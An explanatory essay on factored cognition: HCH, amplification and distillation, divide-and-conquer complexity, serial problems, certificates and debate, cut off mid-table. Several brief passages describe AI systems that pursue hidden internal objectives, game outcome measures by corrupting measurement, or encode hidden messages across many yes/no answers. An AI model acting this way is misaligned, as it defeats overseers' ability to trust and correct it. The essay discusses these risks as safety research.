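# Factored cognition: splitting hard problems into steps simple enough to solve without deep search

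## What factored cognition is and why it might make AI safer

Factored cognition means solving a cognitive task by dividing it into many small, mostly independent subtasks and giving each one to a person or program that knows little about the rest. It is also the name of a project at Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. The idea comes largely from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. Both wanted AI systems that reason better than people but reach their answers in ways people can still follow. Whether that is possible depends on how finely thinking can be divided and on what happens within each subtask.

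### One sum, four solvers

Four people can compute ((3+4)×(12−5))+6 without any of them seeing the whole expression, even if each may see and perform only one operation. The first person gets a slip that reads "add 6 to the value of A" and a sealed envelope marked A, which they can't open but can hand on. The second person opens it and finds "multiply the value of B by the value of C", with two more envelopes. The third opens B, finds 3+4 and replies 7. The fourth opens C, finds 12−5 and also replies 7. The second person multiplies these and sends back 49, and the first adds 6 to get 55.

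Evaluating the expression is the task. Each operation is a subtask, a piece that someone can finish without knowing the whole. A decomposition is a way of dividing the task and combining the answers. In a different decomposition, one person would work out everything inside the outer brackets and another would add the 6. The context of a subtask is all the information its solver gets, which for the third person is two digits and a plus sign. The interface is whatever must pass from one subtask to another, here a single number each time. Granularity is how finely the decomposition divides the task, measured by the work left in each subtask. One operation per person is already fine-grained, but a row of people could divide the work further by counting down from 12, one step each.

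Arithmetic is unusually easy to divide this way. The second person needs the value of 3+4 and nothing else the third person might have noticed while working it out, so people have to pass very little information to each other however long the expression gets.

### Recursion, and the limit of recursion

The second person in the chain received a subtask and split it again. This process is recursive, since each person answers their question if they can, and otherwise breaks it into easier questions and delegates those.

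Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the page that introduces the project, uses a thought experiment to show how far the rule might reach. In 15 minutes at a computer, a person can look things up, do some calculations and weigh a few considerations, but they probably can't explain what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like if they have never encountered the subject. In the thought experiment, they can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is as capable as the original and has 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that its reply arrives at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification.

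The hundred copies add 25 hours of thought. If each of them has a hundred copies of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours. One more layer brings it to about 29 years of thinking around the clock, though nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes. It is unclear whether 29 years of thought split into 15-minute pieces can achieve what a physicist does in a few years of continuous study. Ought left open which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach.

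Christiano called the case with unlimited layers HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that same person would if they also had the machine. This is equivalent to a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit. Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful as an ideal to approximate and as an upper bound, because if HCH can't answer a question, neither can any finite tree of the same people working under the same rules.

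HCH gives a definite answer only if every chain of questions ends. If the person always forwards the question unchanged, the tree never ends and no one does any work. The natural way to ensure that the chains end is to make each question easier, in some sense, than the one it came from. This requires a problem that can be split into easier questions, as well as a person who splits it that way.

### From a tree of people to a trained model

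A tree with a million copies in its third layer is too large to use for everyday questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a model to stand in for the tree. The paper calls the human expert H and the model X, and writes Amplifyᴴ(X) for the two working together. H receives a question Q and writes a first subquestion Q₁. A copy of X returns an answer A₁. H then writes the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds H gives a final answer A. X trains on the pairs (Q, A), so that it learns to produce directly the answers that H and several copies of X had to work out in steps.

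Amplification makes a solver stronger by letting it delegate, and distillation trains a model to imitate the amplified system. The two steps alternate. At first the model X answers at random and the human H does everything alone, so X learns only the answers H can give unaided. H can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, X learns to answer these too, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, because a human could never supply enough examples.

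The sum above would take three rounds. In the first, X learns single operations such as 3+4. In the second, H gets (3+4)×(12−5), asks X for the value of each bracket and multiplies the results, and X learns to evaluate expressions of that size in a single step. In the third, H gets the whole expression, asks X for the product and adds 6, and X learns to output 55. The training pair contains only the expression and 55, not the intermediate values 7 and 49.

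The method resembles expert iteration, which produced the Go program AlphaGo Zero, as OpenAI itself noted. The two differ in the source of their training signal. In Go, the rules determine who won, and training uses that result as its signal. No rule can determine within a useful time which of two transit systems a city should build, so the signal has to come from how a human divides the question and weighs the answers. In the transit example from Christiano and colleagues, the human, H, asks separately about usefulness, cost and risks. Each of those questions splits further, down to details such as the interest rate on the debt.

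In this procedure, a decomposition can be inefficient as long as it helps. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies of X directed by H do 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from them. But their experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, so, as they acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can divide real problems even this well.

### Ought's programme

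Ought took up that question. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) described its project as finding out whether agents "who don't know the big picture" can answer difficult questions together. It had published a taxonomy of ways to decompose cognitive work that March, and had since built two prototypes. Mosaic was a web application for trees of questions and answers, and Patchwork was a command-line program with better support for multiple users and automation. Mosaic already had pointers, which serve the same purpose as the sealed envelopes.

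Ought had not yet run any serious experiments, only informal trials with a single user. Those trials can mislead, because a person who splits a question and then answers all the pieces remembers the whole question throughout. Ought wanted to learn how much harder the work becomes when people don't have that context, and planned a first test with about five participants.

Ought's software could store what a person did in a given context and repeat it whenever the same context came up. Ought (2018) reported in December that a person had evaluated two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation that builds every program out of functions applied to functions. The stored actions were then enough to evaluate all later expressions automatically, including exponentiation and infinite loops. When this task is split into small enough steps, the same few situations keep recurring, so a lookup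 table can replace the person. But the lambda calculus has only a few rules, and the contexts that come up in judging an economic policy are unlikely to repeat as often.

By 2022 Ought was making its case in terms of what developers reward in training. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) places AI systems on a spectrum between outcome-based and process-based training. Outcome-based training rewards the final result and lets the system find any route to it. Process-based training rewards individual reasoning steps, judging each by whether it is the right thing to do. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the modules, even though they had no long record of similar telescopes to go by. Ought wanted the same kind of trust in an AI system that reviews the medical literature. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone,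 the system would clarify the question, search for papers, check each paper for relevance, design and risk of bias, and then combine the papers that pass. A person can demonstrate or correct any of these steps. Ought sees reducing long tasks to short steps that make sense on their own as the fundamental problem in building such systems, and equates this problem with factored cognition.

It gave two reasons to want them. The first concerns what AI will be good at. Training on outcomes needs outcomes, and for a thirty-year forecast or a question of AI policy they arrive too late or never, whereas a system for keeping people watching videos gets feedback all day. The second is about gaming. Any measure of outcomes is a proxy for what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. If nobody rewards the measured outcome, there is nothing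 to gain by corrupting it. (A solver could still try to impress whoever judges the steps, so the argument also needs steps small enough to judge well.)

Ought also suggested, more tentatively, that a model has less room to build up knowledge its supervisors can't follow when it does less opaque computation between inspected steps. Ought claimed only that this would lower the risk.

### Rules for tic-tac-toe, search for chess

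The main kind of computation a model might skip on a small step is search, which means generating many candidates and comparing them before choosing one. The model can instead use a heuristic, a learned rule that gives an answer directly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with board games. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, such as completing a line when you can and blocking your opponent's line when you must. A player can follow these rules without imagining any future positions.

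Chess has too many positions for that. The strongest programs Hubinger and colleagues considered used deep search, which looks many steps ahead. These programs tried out moves, replies and replies to replies in a tree search that programmers had written by hand, guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play well without the hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search of its own. This search would happen inside the network and would not be visible in its output. They call a model that optimises internally in this way a mesa-optimiser, and worry that its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

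A player's moves or a solver's answers don't show whether it used rules or search, because both methods could produce the same result. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure. By their definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because although it keeps water in very reliably, it isn't searching for anything.

Small subtasks are attractive because someone who only has to compute 12−5 has no long plans to compare. If we could split a chess-like problem into steps that each resemble tic-tac-toe, perhaps no single step would need deep search.

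Factoring a problem may not eliminate the search, though. Chess, for example, factors quite well. Each solver receives one position, lists the legal moves, sends each resulting position to another solver, and reports the best of the scores that come back. At a fixed depth, solvers stop delegating and score the position by a rule of thumb. No solver does anything harder than pick the best number from a short list, yet the tree as a whole carries out a deep search. The decomposition has moved the search out of the model and into a record that people can read, which is a real gain for anyone worried about hidden objectives. But a reader could verify every comparison in a tree of a billion positions and still not understand why the system chose its move.

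### Two claims

The case for factored cognition rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The competence claim is that enough of the hard problems people care about can be split into simple steps. The safety claim is that a system built this way is easier to check and contains less internal optimisation than one trained only on final results.

Even if the competence claim is true, distillation can undo the safety claim. Christiano and colleagues say that the hierarchical decomposition is discarded when training ends, and that the model may learn heuristics "that treat the problem holistically". They count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently is often much less efficient than considering it whole. The finished model may therefore have gained its ability from a decomposition without keeping any of its structure. Whether it searches internally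 depends on the model itself, and a tidy decomposition during training is weak evidence either way.

Keeping the pieces separate at run time does not guarantee protection either. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi using three networks. One represents the current state, one predicts the next state, and one predicts values and actions. Because the networks train together for reward, the one that predicts the next state need not capture anything a person would recognise as the dynamics of the game. The same can happen to a question-answering system with one model that writes search queries, one that picks out extracts and one that summarises. If people supervise each model on its own job, each step does what its name suggests. Once the query writer is trained on ratings of the final answer, it may drift towards whatever queries raise those ratings.

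The four people with their envelopes are the opposite case. Anyone can check their work, and none of it requires hidden search. But they cannot solve a problem that requires someone to understand general relativity, unless that understanding can be divided among people who each hold a small part of it. If most hard problems are like that, the safety claim could be true of every factored system and still matter very little, because other kinds of systems would do the important work.

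Ought acknowledged this danger, conceding that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one metric, and that structured systems had lost badly to end-to-end ones in computer vision and language processing. It hoped for a mixture rather than purely factored systems. If most systems are largely process-based by the time AI transforms the economy, with small amounts of outcome-based training mixed in, Ought wrote, "we're likely in good shape". But developers will accept that mixture only if the factored part performs nearly as well as what it replaces, which depends on how many hard problems can be split into simple steps.

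## Theory: which problems split into small steps

People can split almost any task into pieces, but this helps only if each piece is easier than the whole, the answers are short enough to use, and combining them takes little work. Computer scientists call this approach divide and conquer, and sorting is a standard example.

### Sorting by halves

To sort eight numbered cards by merge sort, the person in charge hands four cards to one helper and four to another. Each helper splits their cards evenly between two more helpers, and so on down to people who hold one card and return it. Everyone else merges the two sorted piles they get back by comparing the top cards, putting down the lower one, and repeating until both piles are gone.

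A recurrence, an equation that gives the cost of a large case in terms of smaller ones, describes the work:

T(n) = aT(n/b) + f(n)

Here T(n) is the total work for a task of size n, a is the number of subtasks, n/b is the size of each, and f(n) is the solver's own work in splitting the task and combining the answers. In merge sort, a and b are both 2, and merging n cards takes fewer than n comparisons, so T(n) is at most 2T(n/2) + n. With eight cards, one person merges eight, two people below merge four each, and four people below them merge two each. Each of the three levels takes at most 8 comparisons, so the total is at most 24. In general there are log₂n levels, and the total is about n log₂n. Sorting a million cards takes 20 levels and about 20 million comparisons, whereas comparing every card with every other would take half a trillion.

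The tree for n cards has 2n−1 subtasks, of which n are single cards and n−1 are merges. That makes 15 subtasks for eight cards and about two million for a million cards, yet no chain of delegation is longer than 20 steps. The person at the top receives the whole pile but only needs to look at two cards at once. For a million cards, the largest context is therefore two cards if solvers may draw from a pile one card at a time, but all million if they must read everything they receive.

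Algorithm designers use the recurrence to keep T small. Factored cognition depends more on f, because a single person with 15 minutes has to do that part. Suppose combining took n² steps instead of n. The total would be n² + n²/2 + n²/4 and so on, just under 2n², and the person at the top would have to do about half of it alone, no matter how many helpers were available.

A division can also fail because the pieces are hardly easier than the whole. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs means moving n−1 discs out of the way, moving the largest, and moving the n−1 discs back on top. The number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n−1) + 1, which comes to 2ⁿ−1. No solver does anything harder than move one disc, but a stack of 64 takes about 18 billion billion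 moves.

### How short the answers must be

Rafael Harth, who worked out a formal account of factored cognition, began by asking how thinking about a problem for an hour differs from spending that hour solving a well-defined subproblem. Both make progress, and whatever someone learns from the hour of thinking is presumably also the solution to something. Harth proposes that the two differ in the length of the result, where the result is all the information about the subproblem needed to solve the rest of the problem.

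On this account, a good subtask has a short answer that others can use without seeing the work behind it, however complex that work was. A chess player who spends an hour thinking generally about the best move will have ideas about several moves, some half-resolved worries and a better feel for the position, and probably can't summarise all this briefly. If they instead ask how good it is to move the bishop to e5, and find that the opponent can then force a win, they only need to report that the move is terrible, even if the analysis was long.

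Harth compares splitting a problem to writing software. If an amateur can write 50 correct lines in an hour, simple multiplication suggests that a hundred amateurs working 30 hours a week would finish a program of 900,000 lines in six weeks. Harth guesses that this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20, because every piece gets harder to write as the program around it grows. But if the program splits into three parts with narrow interfaces, and a separate team writes each part, each team's job is only slightly harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines. Harth would judge a decomposition by the total complexity it hides.

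One commenter offered a counterexample. Suppose the task is to compute two long bit strings, f(a) and f(b), and then take their XOR, which is 1 wherever the strings differ and 0 wherever they agree. It seems reasonable to give f(a) to one solver and f(b) to another. Both answers may run to a million bits, so this division hides very little detail, but anyone can combine them by comparing the strings bit by bit.

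Harth replied that the final answer is just as long as the two strings, and that it would be better for one solver to produce the left half of the final answer and another the right half, so that each returns half as many bits. This works well if computing half of f(a) takes half as much work as computing all of it. But if every bit of f(a) depends on the entire computation, both solvers do all the work. The commenter preferred to judge a decomposition by its total work, including writing out the context for each subtask and any work that several solvers repeat. That standard seems better, and the recurrence already fits it because f(n) includes reading the answers. Short answers are still a good rule of thumb when the reader is a person who can keep only a few things in mind.

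### Trees and chains

Two people can sort the two halves of a pile of cards at the same time because neither half depends on the other. In a chain of steps, each step needs the answer from the one before.

Cryptographers have built chains on purpose. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes how to encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a chosen amount of time has passed. This requires a puzzle that extra computers can't speed up, and the paper uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number a, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number n, and repeats this on the result, for t rounds in total. Making the reader search for a short key wouldn't work, because a thousand computers can try keys a thousand times as fast as one.

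With n = 77 and a = 2, the first rounds give 4, 16 and then 25, since 16² is 256 and 256 leaves a remainder of 25. The next rounds give 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4, and the tenth gives 16. (The results repeat so soon only because 77 is tiny. With large, randomly chosen numbers, Rivest and colleagues expected no such trouble.)

The puzzle's maker can skip the chain of squarings because they know that 77 is 7 × 11 and can compute (7−1) × (11−1) = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and Euler's theorem lets the maker replace that exponent with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. This gives 2⁴ = 16, the same answer as the squarings. For someone who doesn't know the factors, finding the 60 is provably as hard as factoring n, which takes far longer than the squarings when n is large enough. Rivest and colleagues knew of no obvious way to run the squarings in parallel to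 any large degree, though each squaring can be parallelized a little. They did not prove that no such way exists.

This task is almost ideal for factored cognition. Each solver gets two numbers, squares one, takes a remainder and passes on a single number. Every step follows the same rule and needs no search. A million solvers are no faster than one, because each step needs the previous result, but the work splits as finely as the arithmetic with the envelopes. A problem can therefore be serial and still split into very small steps.

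A chain takes longer to finish than a tree with the same amount of work, because its steps have to be done one after another. The tree of 15-minute thinkers in Ought's thought experiment did about 29 years of thinking. If real people did that work in parallel, and everyone sent out all their questions at once, they could finish within an hour or so. A chain of a million 15-minute steps would take nearly 29 years. One wrong step in a chain also spoils everything after it.

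Faster solvers help. Rivest later published a squaring puzzle intended to last 35 years. According to *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (2023), someone solved it in 3.5 years on an ordinary processor, and specialised hardware then did it in two months. Machines that finish in seconds a step that takes a person 15 minutes would speed up a chain of reasoning in the same way.

### Problems that seem to have no parallel shortcut

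Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many problems in machine learning are serial, like repeated squaring. They compare easy Sudoku puzzles, where several people could fill in different blanks at the same time, with hard ones, where each blank depends on others and extra people would mostly wait.

The formal definition uses circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates arranged in layers. All the gates in a layer can work at once, so the number of layers measures how long the computation takes. A problem of size N counts as parallel if circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of N and a number of layers that grows no faster than a power of log N. Otherwise it is inherently serial.

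The standard candidate for a serial problem is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given its inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows like some power of the problem's size, can be translated efficiently into this one. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore give fast parallel methods for all of them. Most complexity theorists believe no such method exists, but Liu and colleagues had to assume this because nobody had proved it.

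Liu and colleagues add cellular automata to the list. One example, Rule 110, starts from a row of black and white cells and computes each new row from the one above. A cell's colour depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours, so eight rules cover every case. Even so, finding the colour of a cell in row 1,000 generally means going through the rows before it. They hypothesise that the same holds for predicting the motion of many colliding particles, choosing actions in a changing environment and answering mathematical questions.

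A problem can be serial in the worst case even if most instances that come up in practice have a parallel solution. An approximate answer may also be much easier to get in parallel than an exact one.

Inherently serial problems can still suit factored cognition, since the clearest examples already come divided into tiny steps. In a logic circuit, each gate takes a couple of bits and outputs one, and in a cellular automaton, each cell's next colour depends on three colours. Being inherently serial limits how fast a group of solvers can finish, but it doesn't affect the size of the steps.

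It does count against schemes that rely on many short pieces of reasoning run in parallel. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter chains that used the same amount of text in total. A vote is a very crude tree because every voter gets the whole question, so the result is weak evidence about trees that divide the work. But it suggests that on such problems many short attempts are a poor replacement for one long one.

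### Short answers and many questions

A chain can still fail the test of short answers if each step has to pass a lot of information to the next. A step of repeated squaring passes on one number, but a step of Rule 110 passes on a row that may be a million cells wide. A step in a simulation of colliding particles passes on the position and speed of every particle.

One way around this is to ask about one cell at a time, such as "Is cell 7 in row 40 black?" Whoever receives the question asks for the colours of cells 6, 7 and 8 in row 39, looks up the matching rule and replies. The context is now two numbers, three colours and a table of eight rules, and the answer is a single colour. This turns a serial problem with long intermediate results into a tree of easy questions.

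The tree is enormous, however. Each question leads to three more, so one question about row 40 leads to 3⁴⁰ questions about the first row, or about 12 billion billion. Nearly all are repeats, because the whole tree contains fewer than 1,700 different questions. If solvers could look up earlier answers in a shared table, they would have only a modest amount of work to do. But the table would then have to hold the long intermediate results that splitting the problem was supposed to avoid.

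Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that this approach works for any computation. They study a language model with two added operations. One opens a fresh context containing a question, and the other closes that context and returns only the answer. If each context holds S tokens (the units of text a model reads), and S is at least the length of the input, such a model can solve any problem that takes up to about 2^S steps. Each context needs only the input and two counters, one for the current step and one for the position in memory. These counters are small, since counting a trillion steps takes only 40 bits.

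By comparison, a model that works in a single context and keeps summarising its notes to make room can solve the problems that can be solved with about S units of memory. Yang and colleagues proved that no other way of managing a single context does better. They also trained a small model on records of exhaustive search in Go on a 4×4 board. The model evaluated longer searches with separate contexts than with a single one.

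Yang and colleagues state that, under the theorem, questions may have to nest as deep as the computation is long, so a trillion-step computation can leave a trillion questions unanswered at once. Without a table of earlier answers, the number of repeated questions grows as it does in Rule 110. Recursion also doesn't shorten the input, so if one sentence in a long document contains the answer, somebody still has to find that sentence.

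*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) describes a compromise between splitting a computation into whole rows and splitting it into single cells. The method applies to any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on several long tapes. It cuts the computation into blocks of b consecutive steps and arranges them as a tree. Each node simulates one block, using a few stretches of tape as earlier blocks left them, and returns the stretches it has changed, about b symbols in all.

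The tree is about t/b levels high. The obvious way to evaluate it stores an answer of b symbols at every level, which adds up to about t symbols and saves no memory. But Cook and Mertz had recently found a method whose memory use grows roughly with the sum of b and the tree's height, rather than their product. Memory use is then lowest when b is about √(t log t), and the total is also about √(t log t). For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 6 million symbols. The best earlier result, which had stood for 50 years, would need about 25 billion.

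Williams was studying memory, not human reasoning, and a person with 15 minutes could not use a node's answer of 6 million symbols. The tree also recomputes the same blocks many times. The result is interesting for factored cognition because it lets a designer choose a point between two extremes. Passing on everything takes few steps but gives long answers, while asking about one cell at a time gives short answers but takes a vast number of questions. None of these results keeps both the answers short and the number of questions small.

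### How far amplification could reach

The same constructions show what a tree of people consulting copies of themselves could do in principle. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) measures several proposals by the largest complexity class each can reach. A complexity class is a set of problems that computers can solve within some limit on time or memory. Four of these classes matter for amplification.

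| Class | Problems in it | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | a computer can solve them in polynomial time | the idealised person alone |
| PSPACE | a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long it takes | trees of polynomial depth with messages of readable length |
| EXP | exponential time is enough | the same messages with exponential depth |
| R | some program always stops with the right yes or no | messages with pointers to text of any length |

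Each class contains the ones above it. Complexity theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P. They believe that PSPACE is also larger than P, but had not proved it as of 2025. Williams's theorem is a small advance towards a proof. It implies that some problems which need memory proportional to n take close to n² steps, whereas a full proof would have to show that some problem in PSPACE takes more steps than any fixed power of n.

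A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether the first player in a game can win however the opponent replies. Solvers can split the problem position by position, which gives a tree n levels deep for a game of n moves. The tree may have 2ⁿ leaves, but a computer can search it one branch at a time and remember only the current branch. For the same reason, a tree of polynomial depth with readable messages can't solve problems beyond PSPACE.

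Hubinger's own proof uses a chain of copies of the person. Each copy receives a written description of a computer's entire memory, carries out one step of the program, and sends the new description to the next copy. If the program needs only polynomial memory, each description is short enough to read, though the chain may be exponentially long. A reply to the post raised the result to EXP by asking about one memory cell at one moment, as with Rule 110. An exponentially long computation may fill an exponentially large memory, but each cell's number is still short enough to write down.

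Pointers remove the limit on memory. The person sees only the symbol the program is working on, instead of reading the description. They also get two pointers, one to everything on the symbol's left and one to everything on its right, with the contents hidden. They change the symbol, move one place and pass the pointers on. This method works for any program that eventually stops.

These results make the generous assumptions that the person can solve every problem in P without mistakes, that the trained model is optimal, and that the person can consult it freely during training. One commenter pointed out that real people don't fit any complexity class. They can solve small instances of problems that are probably outside P, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem needs grow with its size, but a person's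 time and patience have a fixed limit.

Another commenter was more critical, arguing that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, nobody can build the optimal models that the proofs describe, so a safety argument about those models doesn't cover the models people train. The first commenter replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, and that they trusted a learning algorithm more if it was proven to converge under ideal conditions. Good behavior at the optimum is a reasonable requirement for a proposal, but it is weak evidence about what a trained system will do.

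The size of the trees raises a similar doubt. A game with 100 yes-or-no moves gives a tree with about 10³⁰ leaves. Amplification would need only about 100 rounds of training, because each round adds a layer, so its defenders argue that nobody has to build the tree. But after the last round, a single model would have to give in one step the answer that the whole tree would compute. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, this would require a shortcut that most complexity theorists think doesn't exist. Amplification could still work well on problems where the tree contains regularities a model can learn.

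All these proofs also begin with a program that already solves the problem, and people only carry out its steps. Nobody has such a program for choosing between two transit systems. Harth's formal account helps to show what is missing. It assigns every statement a difficulty for a given person. An explanation of a statement is a list of other statements, one of which is that the rest together imply it. At the lowest level are the statements the person can check directly. The next level adds everything they can explain using only those, and so on upwards. A tree can establish a statement only if it lies on one of these levels, but somebody also has to find the explanation. (In debate, a related scheme, a trained model supplies it.)

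Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is at a low level. If you multiply together any finite list of primes and add 1, none of the primes on the list divides the result, so its prime factors are new. A schoolchild can check each step. But someone who has never seen the proof would have to think to ask how to build a new prime from a list of old ones, and the original question doesn't mention lists. HCH can ask a great many useless questions and still reach that one, but whether it does depends on how many other questions look just as promising.

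## Theory: irreducible problems and yes/no answers

People call a problem irreducible for different reasons. Its parts may depend on one another so heavily that whoever solves one part needs nearly all the context. A good division may exist but be as hard to find as the solution itself. Or one step may need an insight that nobody can split further.

### A drone, a maze and an insight

Suppose four engineers design a camera drone, one each for the motors, battery, frame and camera. The motor engineer needs to know the drone's weight, which depends heavily on the battery, and the battery engineer needs to know how much power the motors use. A heavier camera changes both the weight and the power, and the best fix for blurry pictures might be a stiffer frame instead of a better lens. Before long, the interface between the parts covers the whole design, and every engineer needs to know all of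 it.

A problem can be reducible even when every part of the input affects the answer. Whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s depends on every bit, since changing any one of them reverses the answer. But two people can each count half the string and report only "odd" or "even", and they can split their own halves further. The drone is harder to split up because no engineer can summarize their part so briefly. What the others need to know about the battery changes as they make their own decisions.

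Finding a route through a maze can be split into simple steps, but the right splits are hard to find. Someone who knows the middle junction of a route can give each half to a different helper. The helpers can do the same, until each solver only has to confirm that a corridor joins two neighbouring junctions. But nobody knows which junction is in the middle until they know the route. Solvers could try every junction as the midpoint. In a maze with 1,000 junctions, each question would then lead to about 2,000 more, and ten levels of this would produce about 10³³ questions. One person marking their path with chalk could explore the whole maze in a few thousand steps. Mathematical proofs such as Euclid's are often also hard to split without already knowing the solution.

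In 1948 Claude Shannon had the idea of measuring the information in a message by how uncertain its reader was beforehand. He listed a few properties such a measure should have and proved that essentially only one formula has them. But it is unclear which easier questions would have led a group of people to the idea if none of them already had it.

Insights may only look indivisible. People can't report most of the false starts and half-remembered examples behind a new idea, so a long search may feel like a single step. In that case an insight, like the maze, can be divided, but nobody knows how. Other knowledge may have no argument behind it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things, step-by-step reasoning and generalising from data. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense from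 experience that one approach will get messy and another won't. Factored cognition can divide a chain of reasoning, but it has little to divide when a judgment rests on a feel for what usually works.

### An answer with no parts

Shannon's formula also gives the amount of information in a yes/no answer. If the answer is "yes" with probability p, it carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

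bits. An answer that could equally well be yes or no carries 1 bit. One that is "no" 99% of the time carries 0.08 bits, because the reader could nearly always have guessed it. A low-entropy output is an answer like these, which tells its reader very little beyond what they already expected.

A yes/no answer is ideal for a subtask in the middle of a tree, because Harth wanted short results and no result is shorter. It is harder to use at the top of the tree, where someone has to decide whether to believe the final answer. People can write and check an essay or a proof one piece at a time, and a reader who finds a mistake also learns where the work went wrong. A yes or no has no pieces to check, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right.

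A short answer can also be right for a bad reason. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that answered a multiple-choice question about two pairs of magnets. In the picture, the first pair had two south poles facing each other, so those magnets repel. The model mistook them for a north and a south pole that attract, but still chose the correct option. A training signal based only on the chosen option would have rewarded this answer. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes the same weakness in a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, where a correct letter earned the reward no matter how illogical the reasoning was.

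The problem is worse when one answer is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 medical scans show a tumour. A solver that always answers "no" scores 99%, and one that finds half the tumours with no false alarms scores only 99.5%. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a decomposition works.

Asking several solvers helps less, too. If ten people answer a yes/no question and six are wrong, the six all give the same answer and win the vote. If the question asks for an eight-digit number, the six will often make different mistakes, and four people who agree on the correct number win with a minority. (This fails when everyone falls for the same trap.)

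A shorter answer doesn't mean less work. To find the smallest factor of 77 above 1, you could ask whether it has a factor from 2 to 5 (no), from 2 to 7 (yes) and from 2 to 6 (no), which leaves 7. For a 2,048-bit number, about a thousand such questions would be enough. If they were all easy, factoring would be easy too, so some of these yes/no answers must be nearly as hard to get as the factors themselves.

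A yes/no answer does have one safety advantage, because it leaves little room for hidden influence. An Oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle, describes one that must choose its answer from a short list as among the safest designs, because having few possible answers limits its scope for manipulation. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes the opposite case. Coding tasks and requests for research advice have many acceptable answers, and a misaligned system could choose among them to serve its own ends over many tasks. A yes/no question with a definite answer has only one acceptable answer. But 8,000 yes/no answers could together carry a kilobyte of hidden message, and a single wrong answer can do a lot of harm if the question is whether a drug is safe.

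### Asking for a certificate

A yes/no answer is a single bit, with no parts to check, so people can ask for a certificate, which is evidence that lets them check the answer without repeating the work. For example, if the question is whether 77 is composite, a reader can check the answer "yes, 7 × 11" by multiplying. The multiplication is easy even for numbers whose factors took years to find, and it can be split into single-digit operations.

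A yes/no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. For example, a school may want to fit 100 exams into five time slots so that no student has two exams at once. A timetable that works is a certificate that this is possible. The obvious way to prove it impossible is to check all of the about 10⁷⁰ timetables and find a clash in each. Most complexity theorists believe that some impossible cases have no short certificate of any kind.

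Some problems have certificates that are easy to check for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers. For example, 7 × 11 proves that 77 has no factor from 2 to 5, because both numbers are prime and 77 can't have any other prime factors. Deciding whether a number has a factor from 2 up to a given limit is in both NP and coNP. Certificates make the answers easier to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find the answers for large numbers on an ordinary computer.

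"Here are the factors" is easier to check than "no winning move exists". Proving the second requires a good reply to every move, then to every move that could follow, and so on to the end of the game. The full proof is a tree that may be nearly as large as the game tree itself.

Some answers have no natural certificate. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and rewards it for validly proving or disproving the statement. It gives no proof reward for "unknown" and relies instead on a label supplied in advance, because failing to find a proof either way doesn't show that none exists. Most practical questions, such as which transit system to build, have neither a label nor a mechanical checker.

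### Two players and one path

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using an opponent where no certificate is available. Two AI models, Alice and Bob, answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and a win for one is a loss for the other. If Alice suggests a holiday in Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, Alice can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't have to list everything about both places, because the debate follows one line of argument until one of them gives up.

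A small game shows how one line of play can answer a question about a whole game tree. White moves left or right, then Black does, then White again, and the table gives the winner for each sequence of moves.

| White's first move | Black's reply | White then goes left | White then goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | Black wins | White wins |
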